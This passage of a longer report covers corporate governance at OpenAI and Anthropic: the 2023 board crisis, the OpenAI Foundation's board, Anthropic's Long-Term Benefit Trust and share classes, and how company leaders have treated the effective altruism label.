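The directors could choose a chief executive, but they couldn't make the staff work for that person. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and computing power, and its agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to the technology developed so far, short of AGI. Nadella testified that he feared the departing staff would start a new company and wanted to "hang onto the band" one way or the other. If the employees had left, the directors would have had hardly anyone to carry out OpenAI's mission.

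The staff also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the deal at risk. While Microsoft was considering hiring nearly all of OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's shares, or $29 billion with them. The smaller figure averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though the shares were surely divided very unequally and some may have belonged to former staff. Toner and McCauley owned no shares, which protected them from a conflict of interest but also left them with nothing to offer anybody.

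Money probably doesn't explain all 745 signatures. Some employees admired Altman, others must have feared for their jobs, and the directors gave none of them a specific reason to accept his dismissal. The directors also had not consulted Microsoft or the other investors beforehand. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

Murati might have changed the outcome by telling her colleagues what she had told the directors, but she instead joined the executives who wanted Altman back. Toner testified that Murati waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", as quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The directors had to defend their conclusion without public support from Murati, their main witness.

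When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would violate its mission, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembered her putting it more bluntly. Her answer was a defensible reading of the directors' duty, which they owed to humanity and not to a company. But it was hopeless as a negotiating position, because it gave people with most of their wealth in OpenAI reason to think the board might be content to lose it. Sutskever himself thought that destroying OpenAI at that moment would definitely not have been consistent with the mission.

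Publishing the memo on the first day might have split the staff, but it could not have removed Microsoft's offer or made the shares less valuable. A board can dismiss a chief executive who needs the organisation more than it needs him, but in November 2023 Altman could have taken OpenAI's staff to Microsoft. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself had failed and that governments needed to regulate AI companies (summarised in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024).

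### Who governs OpenAI now

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the replacements lacked the safety experience of the directors who had left.

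In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a more conventional for-profit company. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors. In July 2026 David Vélez of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY joined the boards of both the foundation and the company, which was considering going public, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Taylor was still chairman. Altman, D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone were also directors, according to *OpenAI备战2027IPO 任命两大金融CEO入董事会* (CFi.CN, 2026). None of these people is known to have held an EA post.

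Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, about three years after the old directors had considered him but failed to agree on any safety expert. His advisory role at Open Philanthropy connects him to effective altruism, but OpenAI had ample reason to want one of its own former researchers regardless of that connection.

Christiano serves on the board's Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). This power is narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive, but the committee can use it without asking staff to accept a new one.

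In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI, like every other developer, by behaviour and results they could verify themselves, and did not ask anyone to take his presence as an endorsement.

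## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company who elect part of its board. Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, became one of the trust's first five trustees in 2023. All five had some tie to effective altruism, and three had held posts at EA organisations. By late 2026, only one of the four trustees had held such a post. If the movement has ever had formal power over Anthropic, it was through the trust.

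### How the Trust works

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates how this differs from an ordinary corporation with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, whatever they thought of him. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had more freedom to refuse.

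However, shareholders normally elect the directors of such a company too, and can replace any who put the public first too often. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company addressed this by creating a special class of shares, Class T, for the Trust alone when it closed a funding round in May 2023. The shares carry the right to elect and remove some of the directors, but they have no economic value, so the trustees gain nothing from them if Anthropic prospers.

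According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed and the company reached certain milestones. The Trust now elects directors to four of the board's seven seats.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. A trustee who wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model would have to persuade the directors or help replace them. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) presumes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that this notice exists so the trustees can act through their directors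 in time.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which protects them from investors but makes it hard for anyone outside the group to replace a trustee who does the job badly.

The 2023 design also let shareholders change the Trust without its consent if a large enough majority agreed. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an experiment and raised the required majority as the Trust's power grew. The entry *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in Longterm Wiki, an online reference that uses a language model to check its entries, puts the threshold at 85% of the voting power from November 2025. That figure predates the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026. A review by loops found no clause in the new charter that lets other shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the Trust's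 own agreement.

### The founders' special share

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls its governance structure "novel". The structure requires five classes of shares. The table is based on the filing and on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

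| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
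| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class F consists of a single share, which decides almost everything that shareholders vote on, including the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. Anthropic cannot dilute this share by issuing more stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, kept these terms.

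The founders can therefore give away nearly all their wealth and keep their votes. Each held about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the company had around 17 billion shares. On those figures, the founders owned about 10% of Anthropic. After donating 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they would own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the general votes.

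Dario Amodei also votes some shares he doesn't own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements that permanently give him the voting rights to Anthropic stock held by two charities.

Founders often keep control of technology companies in this way. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's founders have accepted an unusual limit, since somebody else elects most of their board. Anthropic justifies their remaining power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The founders may well understand the mission better than a pension fund would, but their understanding doesn't give outsiders a way to correct them if they misjudge it.

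### Who would win a dispute

On the day Anthropic listed, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict. The answer depends on which parties are in dispute.

The founders could outvote all public shareholders combined by 50.1% to 49.9%. They could therefore block a shareholder proposal to abandon an expensive safety measure, or one to adopt stricter measures. Anthropic warned investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

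There are two exceptions. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide. The share also disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

Public shareholders also have no vote on the Trust's four directors. They could abolish the Trust only with the founders' help. If the old 85% threshold still applied and counted the founders' special share, the founders would need another 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the other votes.

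A dispute between the founders and the Trust would be much closer. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter, so the Trust's directors could block such a proposal on the board and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. But the board needs no shareholder vote to replace the chief executive or stop him from releasing a model. On those decisions, the Trust's directors would win by four votes to three if the Trust had filled its four seats and they voted together.

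Anthropic's employees can change this balance of votes. One of the Trust's four seats belongs to a "designated" director, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains, relaying a TechCrunch report. If the Trust chooses someone for this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. If the designated director sided with the founders, and the committee and employees blocked the Trust from removing him, the founders' side would have four votes and the Trust's would have three.

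Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic founder, sits on the nominating committee, which can refuse the Trust's choice of director. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts companies in which one holder controls the board. The Trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, which allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

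The founders also benefit when a Trust-elected seat is empty. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by late October. That left six directors, half of them elected by the Trust. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have broken a tie against all three Trust-elected directors.

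In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. That seems right as long as the founders stay united and popular with the staff. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because nearly all the employees were ready to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal vote on one of the Trust's directors.

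Once the founders have gone, the special share will lapse and the board will divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would become the most powerful people in the company's governance. Their choice of successors may then matter more than anything they decide now.

### The trustees and their ties to effective altruism

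Nine people have served as trustees. The table lists them by the year they joined.

| Trustee | On the Trust | Main post | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023– | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | EA-affiliated: former managing director of GiveWell |
| Zach Robinson | 2023–January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | EA-affiliated: both posts |
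| Paul Christiano | 2023–2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | EA-affiliated: technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023–January 2026 | Head of the charity Evidence Action | EA-linked: GiveWell recommended and funded its work |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND, a research institute | EA-linked: founded a think tank that Open Philanthropy largely funded |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025– | Head of the Center for a New American Security | EA-linked: Open Philanthropy has funded this think tank |
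| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January–August 2026 | Former California judge; headed the Carnegie Endowment | EA-linked at most: Carnegie hosted Holden Karnofsky in 2024 |
| Ben Bernanke | June or July 2026– | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | None known |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026– | Harvard physicist | None known |

Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, is the hardest to classify. The organisation treats children for parasitic worms and helps poor communities disinfect their drinking water. GiveWell listed the deworming programme among its top charities for years and has directed large grants to the organisation. Effective altruists therefore admired Evidence Action, which partly depended on their money.

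This doesn't make Bahl EA-affiliated. Helen Keller Intl, which provides the vitamin A supplements that GiveWell recommends, dates from 1915 and did not become an EA organisation when GiveWell approved of one of its programmes. If GiveWell's approval were enough, every nurse and accountant at a recommended charity would be EA-affiliated. Evidence Action is a closer case because it exists to expand cheap programmes that work in trials, which is very nearly what GiveWell looks for. But a development economist could share that aim without ever comparing malaria with AI or thinking about the far future. Bahl is EA-linked through money and a partly shared method, whereas Shah is EA-affiliated because he helped to run GiveWell.

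The distinction changes the count. Three of the five original trustees were EA-affiliated, or four if one includes Bahl, or all five if any Open Philanthropy grant counts as affiliation. By any of these standards, the movement's presence on the trust has fallen. After Matheny and Christiano left, two of the remaining three trustees were EA-affiliated. By late 2026, the only one of the four trustees with an EA affiliation was Shah, whose career has been in global health rather than AI risk.

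The trustees probably made much of this change themselves, since they elect their successors. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees when Fontaine joined in 2025. When Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that the Trust needed leaders who understood how AI was reshaping economies, security and the balance of power between nations. That is a plausible reason to recruit a judge and a national security specialist. A group trying to keep the company under the movement's control would be unlikely to have chosen them.

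### The directors the Trust has elected

The trustees' most important decisions are their choices of directors. They have elected four.

| Director | On the board | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024–May 2026 | Co-founder of the data software company Confluent |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025– | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026– | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former Trump White House official |
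| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026– | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

Anthropic did not announce that the Trust chose Liddell, but loops worked this out by elimination from the charter and the rest of the board.

None of the four directors is known to have held a post at an EA organisation, and none came from AI safety research. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees when Kreps and Hastings joined the board, so even the most heavily EA-affiliated group of trustees to elect a director chose two technology executives.

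The trustees evidently wanted directors who had run or supervised large organisations, and there is a good case for that. Ilya Sutskever blamed inexperience for OpenAI's rushed dismissal of Sam Altman, and Hastings and Narasimhan are both experienced. Their careers and fortunes also don't depend on the Amodeis. But trustees who mainly wanted to reassure investors could have made the same choices, and nobody outside the boardroom has seen how these directors vote when safety would cost the company a lot of money.

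The trustees have also been slow to use their power. The Trust's right to elect directors took full effect in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. The Trust exists to provide an independent majority on the board, but it has apparently done so for only a few weeks. Its directors first outnumbered the others on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, and lost that majority when Kreps resigned the following month.

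### Is the Trust secretive, weak or uninterested in safety?

For three years, critics could fairly accuse Anthropic of secrecy about the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on effective altruists' own forum, complained that Anthropic often cited the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety above profit but had not published the details. The post also argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. As late as 22 October 2026, a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in German in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the Trust's agreement and the founders' agreement with the prospectus for its public share sale, though it could have published them in 2023.

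The listing has weakened the original argument that the Trust is powerless. Critics feared that investors would overrule the Trust once safety became costly, but Class A investors now hold less than half of the general votes, and Amazon and Google normally have none. The founders, along with the employees, are now best placed to overrule it. That is an improvement for anyone who trusts the founders more than the stock market, but not for anyone who wanted a check on the founders.

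The trustees' independence also looks less secure than it did. In August 2026 Cuéllar left the Trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic while they serve, but a trustee who hopes to work there afterwards has a reason not to annoy the people who would offer the job. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted on such a hope, but a waiting period between the two posts would remove the doubt.

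Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, calling the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its current membership supports this. Anthropic told investors that the Trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three. Stubbs advises the US government on defence and technology and has written about keeping AI-assisted research reproducible, but the Trust has not had a specialist in AI safety since Christiano left in 2024.

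Anthropic can reply that trustees choose supervisors and don't have to inspect models themselves. A former central banker has experience making unpopular decisions under pressure from markets and politicians, and a specialist could brief him on the rest. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both owe their seats to the Trust. This division of labour is reasonable as long as someone involved can tell when the company's own researchers are wrong. At present the trustees and their directors depend on advisers for that, some of whom will be Anthropic's employees.

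Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The one partial test so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause from its responsible scaling policy. The policy had required the board to consult the Trust before changing it, so the trustees presumably saw the new version beforehand. No trustee is known to have objected. They may have found Anthropic's reasons convincing, as Karnofsky did, or objected in private without success.

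The Trust could answer Mowshowitz without changing any rules by appointing somebody who has spent years working on AI safety. In late October 2026 it had two vacant seats it could use for this, one among its own members and one among its directors.

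## Leaders and employees who reject the label

In March 2025 Zach Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of three trustees who elected part of Anthropic's board. In a *Wired* article published that month, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said of effective altruism (EA) that she didn't identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Her brother Dario had already told an interviewer that he was not an effective altruist. Both remarks came after the collapse of FTX had made it far more damaging to be identified with EA.

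### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2012 when William MacAskill told him he could do a lot of good by earning to give. He became a trader on Wall Street and gave away about half his pay. In 2017 he started the trading firm Alameda Research with several other effective altruists, and in 2019 he founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022, planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to projects meant to improve the long-run future. By September it had committed about $160 million.

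On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a digital token that FTX had created. Four days later a rival exchange, Binance, said it would sell its holdings. The token's price fell and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX couldn't pay them all, because it had secretly let Alameda use their deposits. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, about $8 billion short. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

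The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Effective Ventures, then CEA's legal parent, later agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

The damage went beyond the lost money, because effective altruists had held Bankman-Fried up as proof that earning to give worked, and his reasons for taking risks resembled theirs. In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to take the bet repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), giving about 1.22 after ten rounds, but the chance that anyone survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one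 in 840. Few effective altruists would accept such a bet, but critics could fairly ask which of the movement's principles ruled it out.

Bankman-Fried may not have believed much of this himself. Days after the collapse, he told a journalist at Vox that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front. If so, his crimes are poor evidence of how the ideas affect people who hold them. They are better evidence about the movement's judgement, because *Time* reported in March 2023 that people who had left Alameda in 2018 warned several of the movement's leaders about him years before the fraud came out.

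### What the leaders have said

Somebody who says "I'm not an effective altruist" may never have used the label, or may have used it and stopped. They may object to the movement's organisations and the people in them, or reject its ideas. News reports tend to treat these as the same, though a person can easily do one without the others.

| Speaker | Date | Statement | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
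| Dario Amodei | July 2023 | Not an effective altruist, but "very sympathetic to a lot of it" | Declines the label, keeps many of the ideas |
| Sam Altman | Reported November 2023 | EA is an "incredibly flawed movement" | Rejects the movement |
| Daniela Amodei | March 2025 | Doesn't identify with the terminology | Declines the label |
| Amanda Askell | March 2025 | Has met effective altruists at Anthropic, but EA is "not a theme" there | Describes the staff, says nothing of herself |
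| Daniela Amodei | Later | Compares herself to someone who shares parts of an ideology but belongs to no party | Declines membership, admits shared ideas |

Altman is the only one of the four who has attacked the movement. The Wall Street Journal quoted his criticism a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed him, but he had apparently made it before the dismissal. He isn't known to have ever called himself an effective altruist. He also hasn't rejected the idea about AI that people most associate with the movement. In May 2023 he, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By contrast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC the following month that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous".

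Dario Amodei made his remark on a New York Times podcast, and Shultz, who quotes it, thinks Amodei and his sister are "full of it". Taken by itself, though, the remark summarizes Amodei's record fairly accurately. He had advised GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and taken the movement's giving pledge, but he is not known to have called himself an effective altruist before 2023.

He may also have arrived at some of the ideas independently of the movement. 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times investigation, reports that a friend from his first years at university recalled a serious discussion of how many chickens' lives equal one human life. He also argued that it was acceptable to eat crabs because they have no spine, and another friend asked why a spine should matter. This was around 2001, a decade before effective altruism had a name. Someone who was already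 comparing the value of lives at 18 could later agree with effective altruists on many points without feeling that he had joined their movement.

Daniela Amodei's position has changed more than her brother's, and she has come closer than the other leaders here to dropping the label. On their 2017 wedding website, she and Karnofsky said they were excited about effective altruism and gave a good one-line definition of it. By 2025 she did not identify with the term.

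Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge. The 46th, who is outside the labs, has since unambiguously dropped the effective altruist label, saying that the movement got too stupid for him.

### Employees who still use it

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and works on Claude's character, has closer ties to the movement than her remark to *Wired* suggests. She was the 67th person to sign the same pledge and was once married to MacAskill. Her doctoral thesis was about how to compare outcomes when the number of people affected is infinite, a problem that particularly concerns longtermists. She still mentioned the pledge on her personal website in 2025.

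Another Anthropic employee described the staff differently that spring. Writing on the effective altruists' forum, the employee said they identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too, and got "enormous amounts of value" from the community. They considered Anthropic "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", but vastly less so than an actual EA organisation. They thought Askell's and Amodei's quotations were pretty misleading in isolation, but sympathised with anyone whose words a journalist might search for the most damning line.

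Neither account includes a number. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many also came from effective altruism. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. If, to use invented figures, half of the first 100 were effective altruists and 3% of the next 4,900 are, the total would be 197, or about 4% of the staff. An early employee could then truthfully say that she was surrounded by effective altruists, while a recent one could truthfully say that he had met only a couple. The 4% would still understate their influence, because early employees tend to hold the senior posts and larger stakes.

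### Has Anthropic been candid?

Two days after the *Wired* article appeared, the pseudonymous writer burner2 (2025) accused Anthropic of dishonesty in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a title that plays on the words OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Altman. The writer argued that Anthropic has strong ties to effective altruism, that the two women knew this, and that their answers would lead a reader who knew nothing else to think the ties were slight. In the writer's view, the company had apparently decided to keep its distance from an unpopular brand, and if it is evasive about things anybody can look up, people should trust it less when the stakes are higher.

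The ties are real, but the evidence on burner2's list varies in strength. A sitting head of CEA among the trustees is strong evidence, as are early investments from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's largest donors. Pledges made more than ten years earlier show much less. The list also includes a company value about maximising good outcomes for humanity in the long run, which plenty of firms could adopt. In the discussion that followed, burner2 said the trustees had a veto over the company, a power they have never had.

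Defenders of the founders point out that the founders never publicly took the label, and that sharing a movement's ideas doesn't make anyone a member of it. Both points seem correct, and would be a good answer to anyone who accused Daniela Amodei of lying about her identity. But burner2 expressly allowed that the Amodeis need not identify with effective altruism, and objected to the impression they gave of the company, which could mislead people about its ties to the movement even if neither of them is a member.

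The part of her answer that is hardest to defend is the claim that she is "not the expert on effective altruism". One commenter objected that nobody should assume a woman is an expert because her husband is one. That is fair, and next to Holden Karnofsky hardly anybody is *the* expert. But the evidence of her knowledge doesn't rest on the marriage alone. She had lived with Karnofsky and her brother in a group house, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, and had defined the movement accurately for her wedding guests. (Several people on the forum found it a low blow to quote a wedding website at all. Others replied that it had an audience in the hundreds, and that the views of somebody with so much influence over AI are a matter of public interest.)

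A defender of Anthropic, who counted 44 quoted words in all, noted that the *Wired* article also mentioned the early investors' links to effective altruism, so someone who read the whole piece would have learned that there was a connection. This clears *Wired* of misleading readers more than it clears Anthropic, because the journalist supplied the information and the interviewees played it down. Another defense is that most of the staff came later and from elsewhere. That supports Askell's statement better each year, but it was weaker in March 2025, when the company was far smaller, and it doesn't apply to the trustees or the founders.

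The evidence for a deliberate policy is thin. Two remarks in one article don't establish a pattern, as a critic of the post pointed out, and people often express themselves badly in interviews. Dario Amodei had also volunteered his sympathy for effective altruism in 2023, which would have been odd under a policy of denial. However, Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. Fortune reported the move the next month, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed it when asked. Companies seldom announce new members of technical staff, but hiring the president's husband to work on safety policy is unusual, and it would have been better for Anthropic to disclose it before the press did.

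One commenter thought none of this should lower people's trust, since nearly every executive of a company worth $61.5 billion talks this way. The commenter was surprised that effective altruists were surprised. They seemed to think that sharing their values protects a person from the pull of money and power as the measles vaccine protects against measles. After FTX, the commenter argued, they should see it as more like a flu vaccine, which is worth having but shouldn't be the only precaution.

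That is good advice about executives in general, but it doesn't excuse the answer. It is also a reason to take the episode seriously, because Anthropic has often asked people to rely on its leaders' intentions. Some of its early backers believed it would not push the frontier of AI forward, and the company seems never to have told them plainly that its plans had changed. The *Wired* remarks are much less serious, but in both cases listeners could easily form a belief that was convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders had to correct it.

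The record supports the claim that Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were strong and that two of its best-known people made them sound weak. It doesn't show that anyone instructed them to do so, and a few clumsy sentences are weak evidence of how the company would behave in a crisis. Daniela Amodei could have avoided the dispute by saying, as burner2 suggested, that many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles.

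### Why keep a distance?

The obvious reason to reject the label is to protect one's reputation. Dario Amodei's remark came eight months after FTX failed, while Bankman-Fried, who had led Anthropic's largest early funding round, was awaiting trial. Both Amodeis have disowned the label rather than the ideas, which fits that explanation. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dario Amodei rarely spoke to the general press before 2023 and few journalists would have thought to ask him about the label.

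It is also unclear how much harm the label does. In the argument over burner2's post, one person insisted that nobody cares about effective altruism except effective altruists and a few bad-faith critics, and guessed that at most a fifth of people in the technology industry had heard of it. Others replied that more people have heard of it in the part of Silicon Valley that works on AI, and that it has a bad reputation there because many blame the movement for Altman's dismissal. The second group seems closer to right about the people Anthropic has to hire and sell to. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Goertzel used a list of Coxon's EA connections to present the resignation as a media operation.

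If enough people avoid the label for this reason, its reputation gets worse. Respectable people have the most to lose, so they drop the label first. The public then judges the movement by Bankman-Fried, which gives others a stronger reason to drop it too. Several effective altruists complained that Anthropic was taking staff and money from a shared pool and declining to acknowledge it. Others replied that the company had given a good deal back through safety research and its early investors' profits.

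Another possible motive is political. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that people close to the president were working to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". A company that wants government contracts has good reason not to help them. But that motive can't explain what he said in 2023, under a different president. It also fits his sister's statements poorly, because her wording became warmer after the *Wired* interview, while the company's relations with the administration did not improve.

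Leaders may reject the label because they disagree with effective altruists. Altman clearly does, but disagreement is a less likely explanation at Anthropic, which kept recruiting from the movement between 2023 and 2025. It hired Karnofsky, who had co-founded two of the movement's main institutions, and Joe Carlsmith, who came straight from one of them. It also kept the head of CEA as a trustee until January 2026.

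By late 2026 Anthropic was in a quarrel, mainly with people who work on AI safety, not all of whom are effective altruists. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco office to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. In 2025, some effective altruists had already wanted to exclude the company from their conferences and the 80,000 Hours job board. A founder who rejects the label today may be distancing himself from people who oppose his company.

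The company's growth probably explains part of what it says about itself. A firm that hires hundreds of engineers who have never read MacAskill would naturally say that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization." But growth can't explain why a founder who knew the movement well in 2017 would call its name outdated.

Some reasons for rejecting the label are more ordinary. The investor Paul Graham has long advised people to keep their identity small, arguing that they reason badly about anything they have made part of it, and many people in technology follow this advice. Others want to be left alone. One commenter who had tried to recruit leaders for EA organisations wrote that a fair number of candidates had declined because they didn't want strangers criticising their personal lives on the forum.

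The most useful evidence for deciding between these explanations would be letters or recordings from before November 2022 in which the founders describe themselves. If Dario Amodei was already telling friends in 2019 that he was no effective altruist, FTX had little to do with his rejecting the label. Leaders' attitudes to rationalism offer another test. It shares many of effective altruism's members and ideas about AI, but its name is less closely associated with Bankman-Fried's, so leaders who avoid the effective altruist label for fear of the scandal should be more comfortable with the rationalist one. A survey of Anthropic's staff by year of hiring would show how far growth has diluted the movement's presence, but nobody seems to have published one. On current evidence, reputation looks like the main reason for the Amodeis' statements up to 2025, and growth seems to be making Askell's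 more accurate over time.

### A slight thaw

Daniela Amodei's comparison with political affiliation is the clearest sign that Anthropic's leaders have become more open. She made it in a profile that also described the company's "deep roots" in effective altruism and the Amodeis' donations to GiveWell in their twenties. On the forum, some effective altruists thought the comparison was more honest than her position in *Wired*, while others thought ridicule had made that earlier position untenable. Both may be right. The comparison is in any case more accurate than the earlier position, which her wedding website contradicted.

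The movement has regained some standing. *The Economist* put it on the cover in October 2026, with an editorial that called it this century's biggest idea, and Shultz reports that some Anthropic employees have suggested they will give part of their new wealth to EA-oriented organisations. A public donation of this kind is better evidence of an employee's views on EA than any answer to a journalist, because it costs the employee money.

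Dario Amodei's rejection of the label has had little effect on how newspapers describe him. In Brazil, Estadão's *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic* introduced him as an adherent of rationalism and effective altruism. When the New York Times investigated his past in the weeks before the share sale, it interviewed his classmates, teachers, friends and colleagues, but he declined to be interviewed, according to 凤凰网.

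## Disputes over regulation between safety advocates and AI companies

Dario Amodei has declined the effective altruist label, but his political opponents still use it against him. A memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 listed him among the people who had built the effective altruism (EA) network. Allies of President Trump accuse Anthropic and EA groups of frightening governments into adopting rules that would keep rivals out. Many safety advocates, by contrast, accuse Anthropic of privately weakening the regulation it publicly asks for.

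### From voluntary promises to a halt

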